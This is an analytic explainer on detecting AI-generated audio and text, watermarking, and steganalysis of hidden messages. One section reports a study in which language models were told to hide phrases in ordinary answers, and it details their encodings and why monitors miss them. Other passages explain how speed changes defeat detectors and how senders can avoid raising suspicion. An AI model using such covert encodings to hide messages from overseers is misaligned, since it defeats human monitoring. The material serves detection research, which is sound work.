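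Human music from an unfamiliar source causes the opposite error, as cover-source mismatch does in steganalysis. On 8,672 human tracks from before 2010, the peak detector was right 94.4% of the time. A neural network that had been almost perfect on the main test was right on only 28.4% and labelled the rest as generated. Looking for a specific physical trace therefore seems safer for musicians than letting a network learn any difference it can find, although the peak detector does well here partly because it tends to label tracks as human.

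### Changes of pitch, speed and format

Anyone with free audio software can move the peaks. Raising a song by one semitone multiplies every frequency by about 1.06, so a peak at 9,000 Hz moves to about 9,535 Hz, away from the frequencies the regression relies on. Liu and colleagues shifted the pitch of generated clips by one or two semitones and changed their speed by 10%. The peak detector then missed 93.6% of them.

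Resampling, which converts a file to another sampling rate, can also defeat a detector. *The AI music arms race* (2025) found that converting songs to 22.05 kHz easily fooled a commercial detector. If the software preserves pitch, this conversion doesn't move the peaks, but it deletes everything above about 11 kHz. For EnCodec, 40 of the 73 peaks in the detector's band would remain.

Compression did less damage to the peak detector, which missed 12.3% of clips after MP3 compression and 7.7% after AAC compression. Compression can cause other detectors to mistake human songs for AI-generated ones. In *ArtifactNet*, Oh (2026) trained a network to isolate the residue that neural codecs leave in a song. An early version flagged 98.7% of human songs in MP3 format because it confused ordinary compression traces with those of a neural codec. Oh then trained it on every song in four formats, and the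 new version flagged 1.5% of human songs in a test with 2,263 tracks.

Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, found a neat remedy for changes of speed. Playing a song α times as fast multiplies every frequency f by α, and on a logarithmic axis multiplication becomes addition:

log(αf) = log α + log f

Playing the audio at 1.1 times normal speed moves a peak at 8,000 Hz up by 800 Hz and one at 12,000 Hz up by 1,200 Hz, so the pattern stretches. On the logarithmic frequency axis, both move up by 0.1375 of an octave. The new detector divides each octave into 1,920 steps, so the whole pattern shifts by 264 steps and keeps its shape.

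The detector slides a learned pattern of peaks along this axis, measures the match at every position and uses the best match as its score. The position of the best match also gives the change of speed. For Suno v5, this estimate was off by 0.0004 on average, so the estimate for a song played at 1.1 times its normal speed would typically be between 1.0996 and 1.1004.

Dugelay and colleagues compared this with their own implementation of the original detector, using speeds from 0.7 to 1.4 times normal:

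| Training tracks | Test tracks | Detector | Suno v5: AUC | Suno v5: F1 | Udio: AUC | Udio: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | Original | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Unaltered | Unaltered | Logarithmic | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Unaltered | Speed changed | Original | 0.745 | 0.008 | 0.864 | 0.021 |
| Unaltered | Speed changed | Logarithmic | 0.986 | 0.732 | 0.932 | 0.574 |
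| Speed changed | Speed changed | Original | 0.817 | 0.675 | 0.918 | 0.842 |
| Speed changed | Speed changed | Logarithmic | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.964 | 0.855 |

An F1 score of 0.008 means the original detector caught fewer than 1 in 100 of the altered Suno songs. Its AUC of 0.745 looks far better because generated songs still tended to score higher than human ones, even though almost all the generated songs fell below the detection threshold. The logarithmic detector performs much better on Suno, but its F1 advantage on Udio nearly disappears once both detectors are trained on altered songs.

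Pitch shifting is harder to handle. The software usually stretches the song in time and then resamples it to the original length. Resampling moves the peaks, which the logarithmic detector can account for, but stretching also changes their strength. On pitch-shifted Suno v5 songs, the detector's AUC was 0.963 but its F1 score was only 0.279, which implies it caught about one song in six. A lower threshold might catch many of the others. Dugelay and colleagues did not test equalization or compression, and their detector still needs training on each new generator.

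### The spectrum of a spectrum

Liu and colleagues also brought out the peaks with a second-order Fourier analysis. They computed the spectrum of a clip, treated its strengths as a new signal, and applied the Fourier transform again. Peaks at every multiple of 150 Hz are evenly spaced in frequency, so the second transform gathers them into spikes at 1/150 of a second (6.7 milliseconds) and its multiples. Many peaks that are each too weak to notice can together produce a visible spike.

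In the paper's example, a ten-second clip from the generator JASCO shows clean, evenly spaced spikes, while a human clip shows a diffuse spread. A single example doesn't establish an error rate. Ordinary music can also produce such spikes, since a held note at 150 Hz has overtones at the same spacing. Averaging over a whole song should reduce this problem, because the decoder's peaks stay at the same frequencies as the melody changes.

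An ideal click contains all frequencies equally, so its spectrum is flat. After a single click passed through EnCodec, the output's spectrum had regular ripples. The click contained no music or message, so the ripples must come from the codec.

### Messages in a waveform

A sender can hide a message in a recording by overwriting the last binary digit of each sample, as with pixels. CD-quality sound has 16 binary digits per sample, so this changes each sample by at most one level out of 65,536. *Combining Different Existing Methods for Describing Steganography Hiding Methods* (2025) describes the change as far below the threshold of hearing, even in silent passages. It estimates that 70% of the roughly 800 audio steganography projects on GitHub use some version of this method.

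A three-minute stereo song at 44,100 samples a second has room for about 15.9 million hidden bits, or 2 megabytes. According to the same paper, the method is easy to detect when the sender uses more than 20% of the available places, but 20% is still about 400 kilobytes, enough for a novel.

The chi-square test for images probably works less well on sound. It relies on neighbouring values differing in how common they are until a message is hidden, but in a 16-bit recording, values such as 1,000 and 1,001 are usually about equally common already. The relations between successive samples are more useful. In *Steganalysis of Recorded Speech*, Johnson, Lyu and Farid described recordings as combinations of basic patterns, reduced them to a short list of statistics, and showed that hidden messages change those statistics.

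### Messages in compressed speech

Internet calls usually use a speech codec, which divides the voice into short frames and describes each frame with a few numbers instead of transmitting samples. Many of these numbers are positions in a fixed list called a codebook. A sender can hide bits in the choice of codebook entry, a method called quantization index modulation.

Suppose a codebook contains the values 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. The sender and receiver agree that 1.0 and 1.4 mean 0, and that 1.2 and 1.6 mean 1. If the value to be encoded is 1.37, an ordinary encoder picks 1.4. A sender who wants to transmit a 1 instead picks 1.2, the closer of the two values that mean 1. Both 1.2 and 1.4 are valid entries, and the difference may be inaudible. A warden can only notice that some entries, or sequences of entries, occur more or less often than in ordinary speech.

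*DASM* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained one detector on four ways of hiding messages in speech streams, including this one. The training favors a detector that still works after small changes to the network's weights, and it emphasizes the hiding methods that are hardest to distinguish from ordinary speech. At an embedding rate of 0.5, meaning that the sender uses half of the available places, average accuracy was 93.1%, about 7.5 points higher than that of the best earlier detector designed for such streams. Accuracy was 82.4% on the hardest method, which hides bits in the numbers that describe the voice's pitch.

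Half of the test samples contained messages. If the errors are evenly split between samples with and without messages, the average false positive rate is about 7%. At that rate, if 1 call in 10,000 contained a message, only about 1 in 750 flagged calls would contain one.

A cautious sender would also use a lower rate. Zhou and colleagues included rates down to 0.1 in their data, while *Hierarchical Graph Neural Network for Compressed Speech Steganalysis* (2025) tested rates from 20% to 100% on clips of half a second to ten seconds. Kugblenu and Vuorimaa (2026) say deep-learning detectors often perform poorly at low rates. Their detector, AUSPEX, examines the raw bits of the compressed stream, how the bits change over time and how stable they are. It also applies a fixed high-pass filter, which suppresses slow variation and keeps rapid changes, much as a noise residual does for an image.

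### Speech from neural codecs and language models

Language models that speak typically generate neural codec tokens. A sender can hide a message in the choice of tokens, as in text, but the warden usually receives only the sound. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) points out that re-encoding even unaltered audio can produce different tokens from the ones the model chose.

The paper describes a watermark that has to survive this. A secret key assigns +1 or −1 to each position in the token sequence, and the model slightly favours one group of tokens at the +1 positions and another at the −1 positions. The detector encodes the audio again and checks whether the tokens follow the key. A match at 550 of 1,000 positions would be fairly strong evidence of the watermark, because chance would give about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16. A warden who guesses the wrong key would also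 find about 500 matches.

Most of the 2026 work on such speech measures whether the intended reader can recover a mark. No one appears to have run a blind test, in which a warden without the key looks for an unknown message, on speech from these models. The 93.1% accuracy on internet calls doesn't show how well such a test would work, because it was measured on older codecs and known hiding methods. For generated audio more broadly, *PRoADS* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that its hidden messages leave the distribution of outputs unchanged, but does not check this with a detector.

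A warden could instead try to destroy any hidden message by passing all speech through a neural codec, much as saving a CycleGAN map as a lossy JPEG destroyed its hidden signal. *NeuMark* (2026) reports that resynthesis by a neural codec can remove watermarks that don't match what the codec preserves, and proposes spreading a 16-bit message over the codec's layers to prevent this.

*Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such preparation helps a message survive. The team hid 32 bits in the compressed representation inside a speech network. After the audio passed through EnCodec, the message reader recovered 78.8% of the bits correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Training for EnCodec raised this to 95.6% in one version and 97.1% in another, which cut the number of wrong bits from about seven to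 about one. Sound quality fell slightly, from 3.73 to 3.51 and 3.43 on a standard scale. Resynthesis is therefore a good defence against a careless sender, but not against one who knows which codec the warden uses. It also adds the codec's own peaks, so a peak detector may classify a person's cleaned recording as machine-made.

### A song with peaks and a recording with a message

A streaming service might carry two tracks. One is a sea shanty from a generator that uses EnCodec, with nothing hidden in it. The other is a home recording by a pianist who has hidden an encrypted letter in the last digits of 20% of the samples.

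The shanty has strong peaks at multiples of 150 Hz, which the peak detector correctly flags, but these peaks are not evidence of a message. A steganalysis test calibrated on human recordings might still flag the shanty, since a decoder's output can differ from a microphone's in many small ways. The proper comparison is with other songs from the same generator.

The piano recording has no such peaks, and the letter doesn't create any. Hiding the letter changes only about 10% of the samples, each by one level, which adds very faint noise at all frequencies. The peak detector's baseline subtraction removes this even rise, so its output is practically the same with and without the letter. A tester would have to examine the samples themselves and compare them with other recordings from the same equipment to find the letter.

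If the service sped up both tracks by 10%, the letter would be lost, because the software would calculate new samples from the old ones and scramble the last digits. The peaks in the shanty would move from multiples of 150 Hz to multiples of 165 Hz, where the logarithmic detector could still find them.

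## Text as a signal: the spectrum of token probabilities

A tester who wants the spectrum of a text usually starts from the sequence of log-probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens, because text has no waveform. After "the kettle began to", for example, a model might give "boil" a probability of 37% and "sulk" 0.7%. The natural logarithms of these are about −1 and −5. The sequence therefore stays close to zero while the wording is predictable and drops at each unlikely word.

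The tester usually doesn't know which model wrote the text, if any did, and may not have access to that model's probabilities. The scores therefore come from a proxy model, such as the small open model GPT-J, and a different proxy would give somewhat different scores. The tester then applies the Fourier transform to the scores in the same way as to a row of pixels. High frequencies mean quick alternation between predictable and surprising tokens.

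### FACE and FourierGPT

*FACE* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses such spectra to measure how closely machine-written text resembles human writing. One of its measures, spectral overlap, divides the area that two spectra share by the area they cover together. Two sets of human texts had an overlap of 0.45 to 0.47. The best machine text had an overlap of 0.44 with human text, and text from a model that always picked the most likely token had an overlap of 0.20.

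The spectra of single texts looked much the same whether a human or a model had written them. When the team averaged 5,000 spectra from each source, the peaks and troughs appeared at almost the same frequencies in human and machine text. Both averages had a peak that the team interprets as a cycle of about 8.3 tokens. The peaks differed mainly in height.

In *Detecting Subtle Differences between Human and Model Languages*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a detector called FourierGPT. A larger proxy model tends to assign higher probabilities to any text, so they rescaled each sequence to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the Fourier transform. This removes differences in the size of the fluctuations, so the detector has to rely on how they are arranged.

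Xu and colleagues tested FourierGPT on 150 pairs of texts for each of nine combinations of genre and model. A classifier trained on the spectra was right between 58% and 83% of the time. A simpler rule, which compares the strengths of the lowest frequencies, was right between 61% and 95% of the time, but it had the easier task of picking the human text from a pair that began with the same words. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the number of frequencies and the proxy separately for each combination and reported the best result.

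Part of the difference came from the first word of GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 began 88 of its 150 answers to biomedical questions with "Yes" or "No", and none of the human answers began that way. Deleting the word moved GPT-4's average spectrum towards the human one.

### SpecDetect

The detector that Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SpecDetect*, developed relies on the size of the fluctuations, which FourierGPT discards. For a text of n tokens with the log-probabilities l(0), l(1), … l(n−1) and the average l̄, the score is

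S = Σ |X(k)|², with the sum running over k from 0 to n/2

Here X(k) is the Fourier transform of the sequence after subtracting l̄ from every value.

A high value of S, called the total energy, counts as evidence that a human wrote the text. The method needs no training apart from choosing a threshold.

The main test used news articles, short stories and explanations from Reddit, with 150 human texts of each kind. Twelve models continued the first 30 tokens of each text to a matching length. With GPT-J as the proxy, SpecDetect had an average AUC of 0.8875. Lastde, an earlier, more complicated method that measures the variety of patterns in the sequence, had 0.8776, and the plain average of the log-probabilities had 0.7596. SpecDetect's lead over Lastde is small for datasets of this size. Its results ranged from 0.78 for Phi-4 to 0.98 for Claude 3 Haiku. The paper gives no detection rates at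 low false positive rates.

A slower version, SpecDetect++, uses the proxy to generate 100 alternative texts and measures how far the original's energy is from theirs. Its average AUC was 0.9259, compared with 0.9246 for the matching version of Lastde.

Luo and colleagues compared several features of the spectrum before choosing total energy. Energy features measure how large the fluctuations are, while others describe their speed and pattern, such as the spectral centroid, which is the average frequency weighted by energy. The energy features clearly separated human from machine text, whereas the speed features overlapped heavily between the two.

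### What total energy measures

Parseval's identity, a standard theorem about the Fourier transform, makes this result easier to interpret. For a sequence of N numbers with the variance σ², once the mean has been subtracted,

Σ |X(k)|² = N · Σ (l(m) − l̄)² = N² · σ²

where both sums run over all N terms. The right-hand side contains no frequencies. It depends on how far each score lies from the average and not on where in the text the score occurs.

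Take a text of eight tokens, two of them surprising:

−1, −1, −5, −1, −1, −5, −1, −1

The average is −2, so six scores lie 1 above it and two lie 3 below it. The squared distances add up to 6 · 1 + 2 · 9 = 24, and multiplying by eight gives a total energy of 192. The table compares this sequence with one that has the same scores in a different order and one with milder surprises in the original places:

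| Scores | Energy at 1 cycle | 2 cycles | 3 cycles | 4 cycles | Total energy | Centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, −5, −1, −1, −5, −1, −1 | 9.4 | 32 | 54.6 | 0 | 192 | 2.5 |
| −1, −1, −1, −5, −5, −1, −1, −1 | 54.6 | 32 | 9.4 | 0 | 192 | 1.5 |
| −1, −1, −3, −1, −1, −3, −1, −1 | 2.3 | 8 | 13.7 | 0 | 48 | 2.5 |

The energies at 1, 2 and 3 cycles count twice in the total because the other half of the spectrum mirrors them. Moving the surprises together shifts energy to lower frequencies and changes the centroid, but the total stays the same. Making the surprises milder cuts the total to a quarter and leaves the centroid unchanged.

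SpecDetect adds up only half of the spectrum, so the order of the token scores can slightly affect its result. Order has no effect when the number of tokens is odd, because the result is then exactly half the full spectrum's total. When the number is even, the fastest wave gets twice the weight of the others, but shuffling the scores in a 200-token text would typically change the result by less than 1%. Shuffling the words would change the scores themselves, since the proxy scores each word based on the ones before it.

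The successful feature is therefore the variance of the log-probabilities, multiplied by a factor that depends on length. A program could calculate it without a Fourier transform. For this feature, the frequency domain contains the same information as the raw sequence, although Luo and colleagues argue that it brings out a difference that noise obscures in the raw sequence. Their own comparison of alternatives also suggests that spectral detail adds little, since a feature that tracks how the spectrum changes from one part of the text to the next had an average AUC of 0.8635, slightly below the 0.8875 for total energy.

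The factor N² could also cause errors. Suppose a machine-written text has half the variance of a human one but is 1.5 times as long. Its score is 1.5² · 0.5 = 1.125 times the human score, so SpecDetect would rank it as more human. The published tests avoid this problem because they compare texts of equal length.

### Why machine text fluctuates less

Luo, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection*, spell out the link to variance and explain where the difference comes from. At each position, they divide the proxy's vocabulary into a head and a tail. The head contains the likeliest tokens, just enough of them to reach a set share of the probability, such as 90%. The tail contains all the rest. If a share γ of a text's tokens comes from the tail, the variance of its scores is

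σ² = (1 − γ) · v_head + γ · v_tail + γ(1 − γ) · (m_tail − m_head)²

where v and m are the variance and the mean of the scores within each group. The last term comes from switching between the two groups. As an invented example, let the head have a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, and the tail a mean of −6 and a variance of 2:

| Text | Tail tokens | Variance within the groups | Variance from switching | Total |
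|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 15% | 1.15 | 3.19 | 4.34 |
| Machine | 5% | 1.05 | 1.19 | 2.24 |

Almost all the difference comes from switching between head and tail tokens. People choose unexpected words more often, while the usual settings for generating text make a model choose mostly head tokens. Luo and colleagues checked this with two proxies and found more tail tokens in human text in all three datasets. The gap was smallest for news articles, where SpecDetect also tends to do worst. The formula assumes that head and tail scores have the same statistics in human and machine text, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

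This account also implies that the detector should be weak on short texts. At the invented rates, a 30-token text would contain four or five tail tokens if a person wrote it and one or two if a machine did, so a few extra tail tokens could erase the difference by chance. SpecDetect was weak on texts of 30 words and improved as they got longer. In the 2025 tests on stories by one model, its AUC rose from 0.75 at 60 words to 0.88 at 150.

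A higher temperature makes a model pick unlikely words more often, which raises γ. When Luo and colleagues increased the temperature or let the model choose from a larger set of words, every detector they tested got worse, but those based on fluctuation declined more slowly than those based on average probability. Above a temperature of 1.2, machine text could fluctuate more than human text, which reversed the ranking. In the invented example, a tail share of 25% would give the machine text a variance of 5.94, compared with 4.34 for the human text.

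SpecDetect is also weak at detecting light edits. When GPT-4 polished individual words in human texts, SpecDetect ranked the polished version as more machine-like in only 52.7% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. When GPT-4 wrote the last two thirds of the text, the figure was 81.0%.

Average probability and fluctuation are also more closely related than the contrast between them suggests. In an analysis of the detectors' scores on stories, one shared component accounted for 84.2% of the variation, while the component that set SpecDetect apart from measures of average probability accounted for 8.8%.

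### WaveDetect and the use of position

A wavelet transform shows where in a text a fluctuation occurs, which a Fourier transform of the whole text doesn't show directly. It slides a short burst of waves along the sequence and records how closely the two match at every position. Repeating this with bursts of different lengths produces a picture with position on one axis and scale on the other.

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *WAVEDETECT*, give this picture to an image classifier. They use the proxy's probabilities directly, without taking logarithms, and trained the detector on about 6 million texts from RAID, a benchmark with 11 language models. Many of the texts had deliberate changes, such as misspellings or paraphrases, that make detection harder. The team also trained a basic version without the altered texts and without texts that the models had produced by random sampling. They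 compared both with FourierGPT and with Binoculars, a detector that compares two language models' scores for the same text:

| Detector | RAID: AUC | RAID: caught at a 0.1% false positive rate | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini: average AUC | Medical and legal texts: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveDetect, full training | 0.979 | 54.7% | 0.793 | 0.956 |
| WaveDetect, basic training | 0.836 | 7.8% | 0.839 | 0.826 |
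| Binoculars | 0.841 | 35.8% | 0.826 | 0.923 |
| FourierGPT | 0.770 | 2.7% | 0.627 | 0.906 |

Catching 54.7% of machine texts at such a low false positive rate is a strong result. If one text in five were machine-written, more than 99% of the flags would be correct. But the basic version, which uses the same wavelets, does slightly worse than Binoculars on RAID, so most of the improvement on RAID comes from the training data. The fully trained version also does worse than Binoculars on the set of GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models, the newest of which date from 2024.

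It is also unclear how much the position information contributes. When Liu and colleagues replaced the wavelets with Fourier transforms of overlapping stretches of text, the AUC on RAID fell only from 0.974 to 0.957, but these transforms also keep position, although more coarsely. Shuffling each text's scores and retraining the classifier would be a more direct test. It still would not be conclusive, because the second stage of training also adjusts the proxy model, which can then learn to put any useful clue in the text into its scores.

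The classifier appeared to use the speed of the fluctuations. It responded mainly to rapid changes in human text and to slower ones in machine text, though the wavelet pictures showed no clear visual difference. SpecDetect's speed features are simple averages, so they may have missed a pattern that a trained network can find. A comparison in *DWT-Fusion*, a 2026 wavelet study, also supports this. On a set of human and ChatGPT answers, total Fourier energy had an AUC of 0.8131, while an energy score from wavelets at several scales reached 0.9872.

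In *AI-Generated Text is Non-Stationary*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had earlier used wavelets to preserve position. They reported an AUC of 0.855 on part of RAID, compared with 0.800 for Binoculars. But their method sums the energy over all positions before classifying the text, so its final three numbers describe scale, not location. They also stated that an AI system did about 95% of the work and advised readers to treat the findings with caution.

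### Would a hidden message change the score?

None of these papers tested its method on texts that contain a hidden message. Their texts are labeled "human" or "machine" or, if mixed, by who wrote or edited each part. A high AUC therefore shows that a detector can often identify who wrote a text. Whether a hidden message would change the same scores depends on how the sender encodes it, as a few invented examples show.

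A sender who uses encrypted bits instead of random numbers to select words, as in the earlier example with "blue", "grey" and "clear", leaves every word's probability unchanged. The scores therefore have the same distribution as before under any proxy, so neither their variance nor their wavelet picture can reveal the message.

A cruder code does change the variance. Suppose the four likeliest next words have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 7% and 3%, and the sender uses them to represent 00, 01, 10 and 11. With encrypted bits, each word now appears a quarter of the time:

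| | Normal selection | Two hidden bits |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | −0.86 | −2.03 |
| Variance | 0.73 | 1.39 |

The variance nearly doubles, but in SpecDetect, high energy is a sign of a human author, so the message makes the text look less machine-made to the detector. A warden would have to compare the text with ordinary outputs from the same model at the same temperature and look for deviations in either direction. In this case the average log-probability changes too, so the warden could notice something odd without measuring fluctuation.

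The sender can avoid most of this by hiding bits only where two words are about equally likely. If "big" has a probability of 40% and "large" 38%, their log-probabilities are −0.92 and −0.97, so choosing between them hardly affects the variance.

The order of the scores can also carry a message. The first two sequences in the table of eight tokens could stand for "yes" and "no", even though they have the same total energy. Their wavelet pictures would differ, but neither would necessarily look unusual.

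The full spectrum could help most when a code has a regular rhythm. Suppose a sender spells out a message using the first letter of every tenth token, and these forced choices lower those tokens' scores by 2 on average. In a text of 200 tokens with a normal variance of 4, this raises the total energy by about 9%, which would be easy to miss among the ordinary differences between texts. But the extra energy is all at multiples of 0.1 cycles per token, where it roughly triples the expected strength. Verse and lists with lines of equal length might produce similar peaks if their opening words are hard to predict, so the warden would need to compare the text with others of the same form.

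## Searching text for a planted message

A warden who suspects the code just described, with a forced letter at every tenth token, can read the message directly from those letters without computing a spectrum. The search is much harder if the warden has only a rough idea of the code, or none at all, and the results must then be interpreted differently.

### Watermarks: searching for a known code

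The simplest case is a watermark, which is hidden information that the developer adds for a declared purpose. Google reported in 2024 that it was adding a watermark called SynthID-Text to answers from its Gemini chatbot.

In one common design, a secret key and the previous token together pick out a random half of the vocabulary at each position. The program slightly raises the probabilities of the tokens in that half (the "marked" tokens) before choosing one. A writer who doesn't know the key will use marked tokens about half the time. The detector uses the key to work out which tokens are marked and counts them. For k marked tokens out of n, it calculates

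z = (k − n/2) / √(n/4)

The top of the fraction is the number of marked tokens beyond what chance would give, and the bottom is the standard deviation of the count. In a text of 200 tokens, chance would give 100 marked tokens with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector finds 130, z is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Only about one in 70,000 texts without the watermark would contain 130 or more marked tokens.

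For a given share of marked tokens, z grows with the square root of the text's length. If 65% of the tokens are marked, as in this example, z is only 2.1 for a text of 50 tokens, and about one text in 60 would reach that by chance. With 800 tokens, z is 8.5. Predictable text, such as a quotation or a standard piece of computer code, contains fewer marked tokens because the model has little freedom to favour them. A repeated phrase, such as a refrain, produces the same marked tokens each time, so the detector should count each distinct pair of neighbouring tokens only once.

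The detector also has to split the text into the same tokens as the model did. Suppose it splits the text differently at 20 of the 200 positions, so that the tokens there are marked only as often as they would be by chance. The surplus then falls from 30 to about 27, and z falls from 4.2 to 3.8. Yan and Murawaki (2025) found in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* that fixing such mismatches made watermarks easier to detect and more robust against attacks.

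These calculations assume that the detector has one key. A warden who doesn't know the key and tries 1,000 wrong ones on an innocent text will typically find one that gives about 123 marked tokens, for a z of 3.2. That would look like a fairly strong result if it came from a single key chosen in advance. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 1 in 70,000, the warden would have to require about 140 marked tokens instead of 130.

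### Trying a family of codes

A warden may suspect a type of code without knowing its details. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a search for such a code works when the researchers know the intended message. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash an everyday question, a private phrase of one to four words and a rule for encoding it, and told them to hide the phrase in an answer that looked normal. They tested six rules and collected 400 answers for each combination of model and rule, for a total of 7,200.

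One rule required the model to write each character of the phrase as eight binary digits, but didn't specify how to put the digits into the answer. A program that searched Gemini's 400 answers for literal zeros and ones found none. When the researchers gave the same answers and the rule to another instance of Gemini, it recovered the phrase from 331 of them, so those answers must have contained the digits in some other form.

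In many cases they were in the lengths of the words. One of Gemini's answers begins "That old union was soon made the first":

| Word | That | old | union | was | soon | made | the | first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Even = 0, odd = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The binary number 01110011 is 64 + 32 + 16 + 2 + 1 = 115, the standard computer code for the letter "s". The answer continues in the same stilted style for 96 words, whose lengths encode "serene lakes", including the space.

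Tailor and colleagues wrote six additional search procedures after examining the responses, and together these found the private phrase in 706 texts:

| What the program reads | Texts |
|---|---|
| Word lengths, even or odd | 158 |
| First letters, A–M or N–Z | 163 |
| First letters as hexadecimal digits (base 16) | 146 |
| Word lengths as hexadecimal digits | 38 |
| First characters as Base64, a common way to write data as text | 14 |
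| First letters, decoded with a substitution alphabet | 187 |

In 507 of these texts, the program recovered the phrase exactly. In the other 199, only the letters matched, not the spaces or capitals. Gemini wrote 675 of the 706 texts, Claude 23 and GPT 8.

A program that tries many readings will sometimes find a phrase by accident. To check for this, the researchers searched each of 1,500 texts for a private phrase that belonged to a different text, and found no matches. If accidental matches occurred in more than about 0.2% of texts, finding none in 1,500 would be unlikely. Even a rate of 0.2% would produce only about 14 accidental matches in 7,200 texts, so chance can't explain most of the 706 matches.

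This is good evidence that the phrases are in the texts, but not that the models deliberately chose these codes. Tailor and colleagues make the same distinction. They treat the results of the added procedures as exploratory because they designed some of those procedures after seeing the texts.

### Why more codes mean more false matches

A warden usually doesn't know the message. This makes accidental matches a much bigger problem than it was in the study.

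An innocent text of 200 words contains 193 runs of eight consecutive words. Each run can be read in two ways, with odd word lengths as ones or as zeros, which makes 386 readings. If we assume for simplicity that each word is equally likely to have an even or an odd number of letters, any particular reading has a 1 in 256 chance of giving the letter "s", so at least one reading will give an "s" nearly four times out of five. Finding "serene lakes" by accident is practically impossible, because all 96 binary digits would have to match.

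Messages of intermediate length cause the most trouble. Suppose the warden would accept any of 5,000 common four-letter words as a message. A four-letter word takes 32 binary digits, which have about 4.3 billion possible values, and the text offers 338 readings of that length. The chance of an accidental word is

338 · 5,000 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.0004

or about 1 in 2,500. That may seem acceptable for one code. But if the warden tries 100 unrelated codes, about 4% of innocent texts will contain a "message" in at least one of them. In a million outputs, that would be about 39,000 false alarms.

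The usual remedy is to divide the acceptable false positive rate by the number of codes. For an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 with 100 codes, each code can produce a false match in at most one text in a million. The warden must therefore ignore short matches or look for confirmation in other outputs from the same model. If a code yields a sensible phrase in one answer and nonsense in the next fifty, the phrase was probably a coincidence, unless the sender used the code only once.

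### Why a failed search doesn't prove absence

A search can only rule out the codes it covers. Before Tailor and colleagues added their six procedures, Gemini had the lowest share of verifiable messages of the three models, at 42.8%. Afterwards, on the same texts, Gemini had the highest share, at 71.0%, while GPT's rose only from 49.4% to 49.8%.

Even the larger set of procedures missed many messages. When the models tried to decode the responses, they recovered the private phrase from 4,821 of them. In 946 of these, about one in five, the phrase didn't appear openly in the text and none of the procedures found it.

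Some of these texts may use codes that nobody has thought of, but others may contain mistakes. A program that looks for an exact phrase will miss one with a wrong letter, whereas a language model can guess the intended phrase. Two of the six rules put the letters of the phrase at the beginnings of sentences. Across 2,400 responses that used these rules, the models recovered the phrase in 294 cases even though the letters were not all in the right places.

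An editing experiment supports this explanation. The researchers changed texts so that the hidden phrase differed by one character, such as "meeia molds us" instead of "media molds us". Gemini still answered with the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases and gave the altered one in four. When they replaced the whole phrase, Gemini gave the new one in 48 of 49 cases. It evidently reads the text, then corrects what looks like a spelling mistake. A warden could also accept near matches, but this would produce more accidental matches.

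The study suggests that having a language model do the whole search is unreliable, even when the model knows the encoding rule. On the same 158 texts with messages in even and odd word lengths, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT 19 and Claude one. Most of the difficulty was in extracting the digits. In a separate test on 72 texts covering all six procedures, GPT recovered 16 messages by itself, 30 with instructions for extracting the symbols and all 72 when the researchers gave it the correct symbols. Claude recovered 5 by itself, 57 with the instructions and 56 with the correct symbols.

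An ordinary program can count letters easily, so it would be sensible to have a program extract sequences such as word lengths and first letters, and a language model look for meaning in them. The earlier warning about accidental matches is especially important here, because a model that corrects spelling may also find phrases in noise.

### Perplexity and trained detectors

A warden who has no idea what the code might be can only check whether the text as a whole looks ordinary. This is called linguistic steganalysis, and it is the text version of the image tests that compare pixels with a reference distribution.

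The simplest statistic is perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. The crude two-bit code from the previous section lowered the average log-probability from −0.86 to −2.03, which raises the perplexity from 2.4 to 7.6. A perplexity of 7.6 alone would be weak evidence of a hidden message, since a poem can easily have a higher perplexity than a recipe.

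Averages can conceal the most telling words. Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, give the example of a sentence about contaminated water that has reached the word "Escherichia". The language model gives "coli" a probability of 99.5%. An older hiding method, based on Huffman coding, assigns binary codes to the four likeliest words and thereby changes their probabilities:

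| Next word | Ordinary text | Text with a hidden message |
|---|---|---|
| coli | 99.5% | 50% |
| species | 0.3% | 25% |
| albertii | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| fergusonii | 0.1% | 12.5% |

A warden who flags any word other than "coli" would catch half of the messages at this position, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. If a text had five positions like this, flagging any text with at least one unlikely choice would catch 97% of messages and wrongly flag about 2.5% of texts without one. Methods that force a message into every word are therefore easy to detect if the warden can compute the model's probabilities.

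Most text detectors, like their counterparts for images, are neural networks that learn from examples with and without hidden messages. They may pick up unusual word combinations or abrupt changes of subject as well as improbable words. The survey by Yan and colleagues covers 60 detectors, most of them variations on this idea. Researchers have increasingly used networks such as BERT, which learn a great deal about language from other text before they are trained to detect hidden messages.

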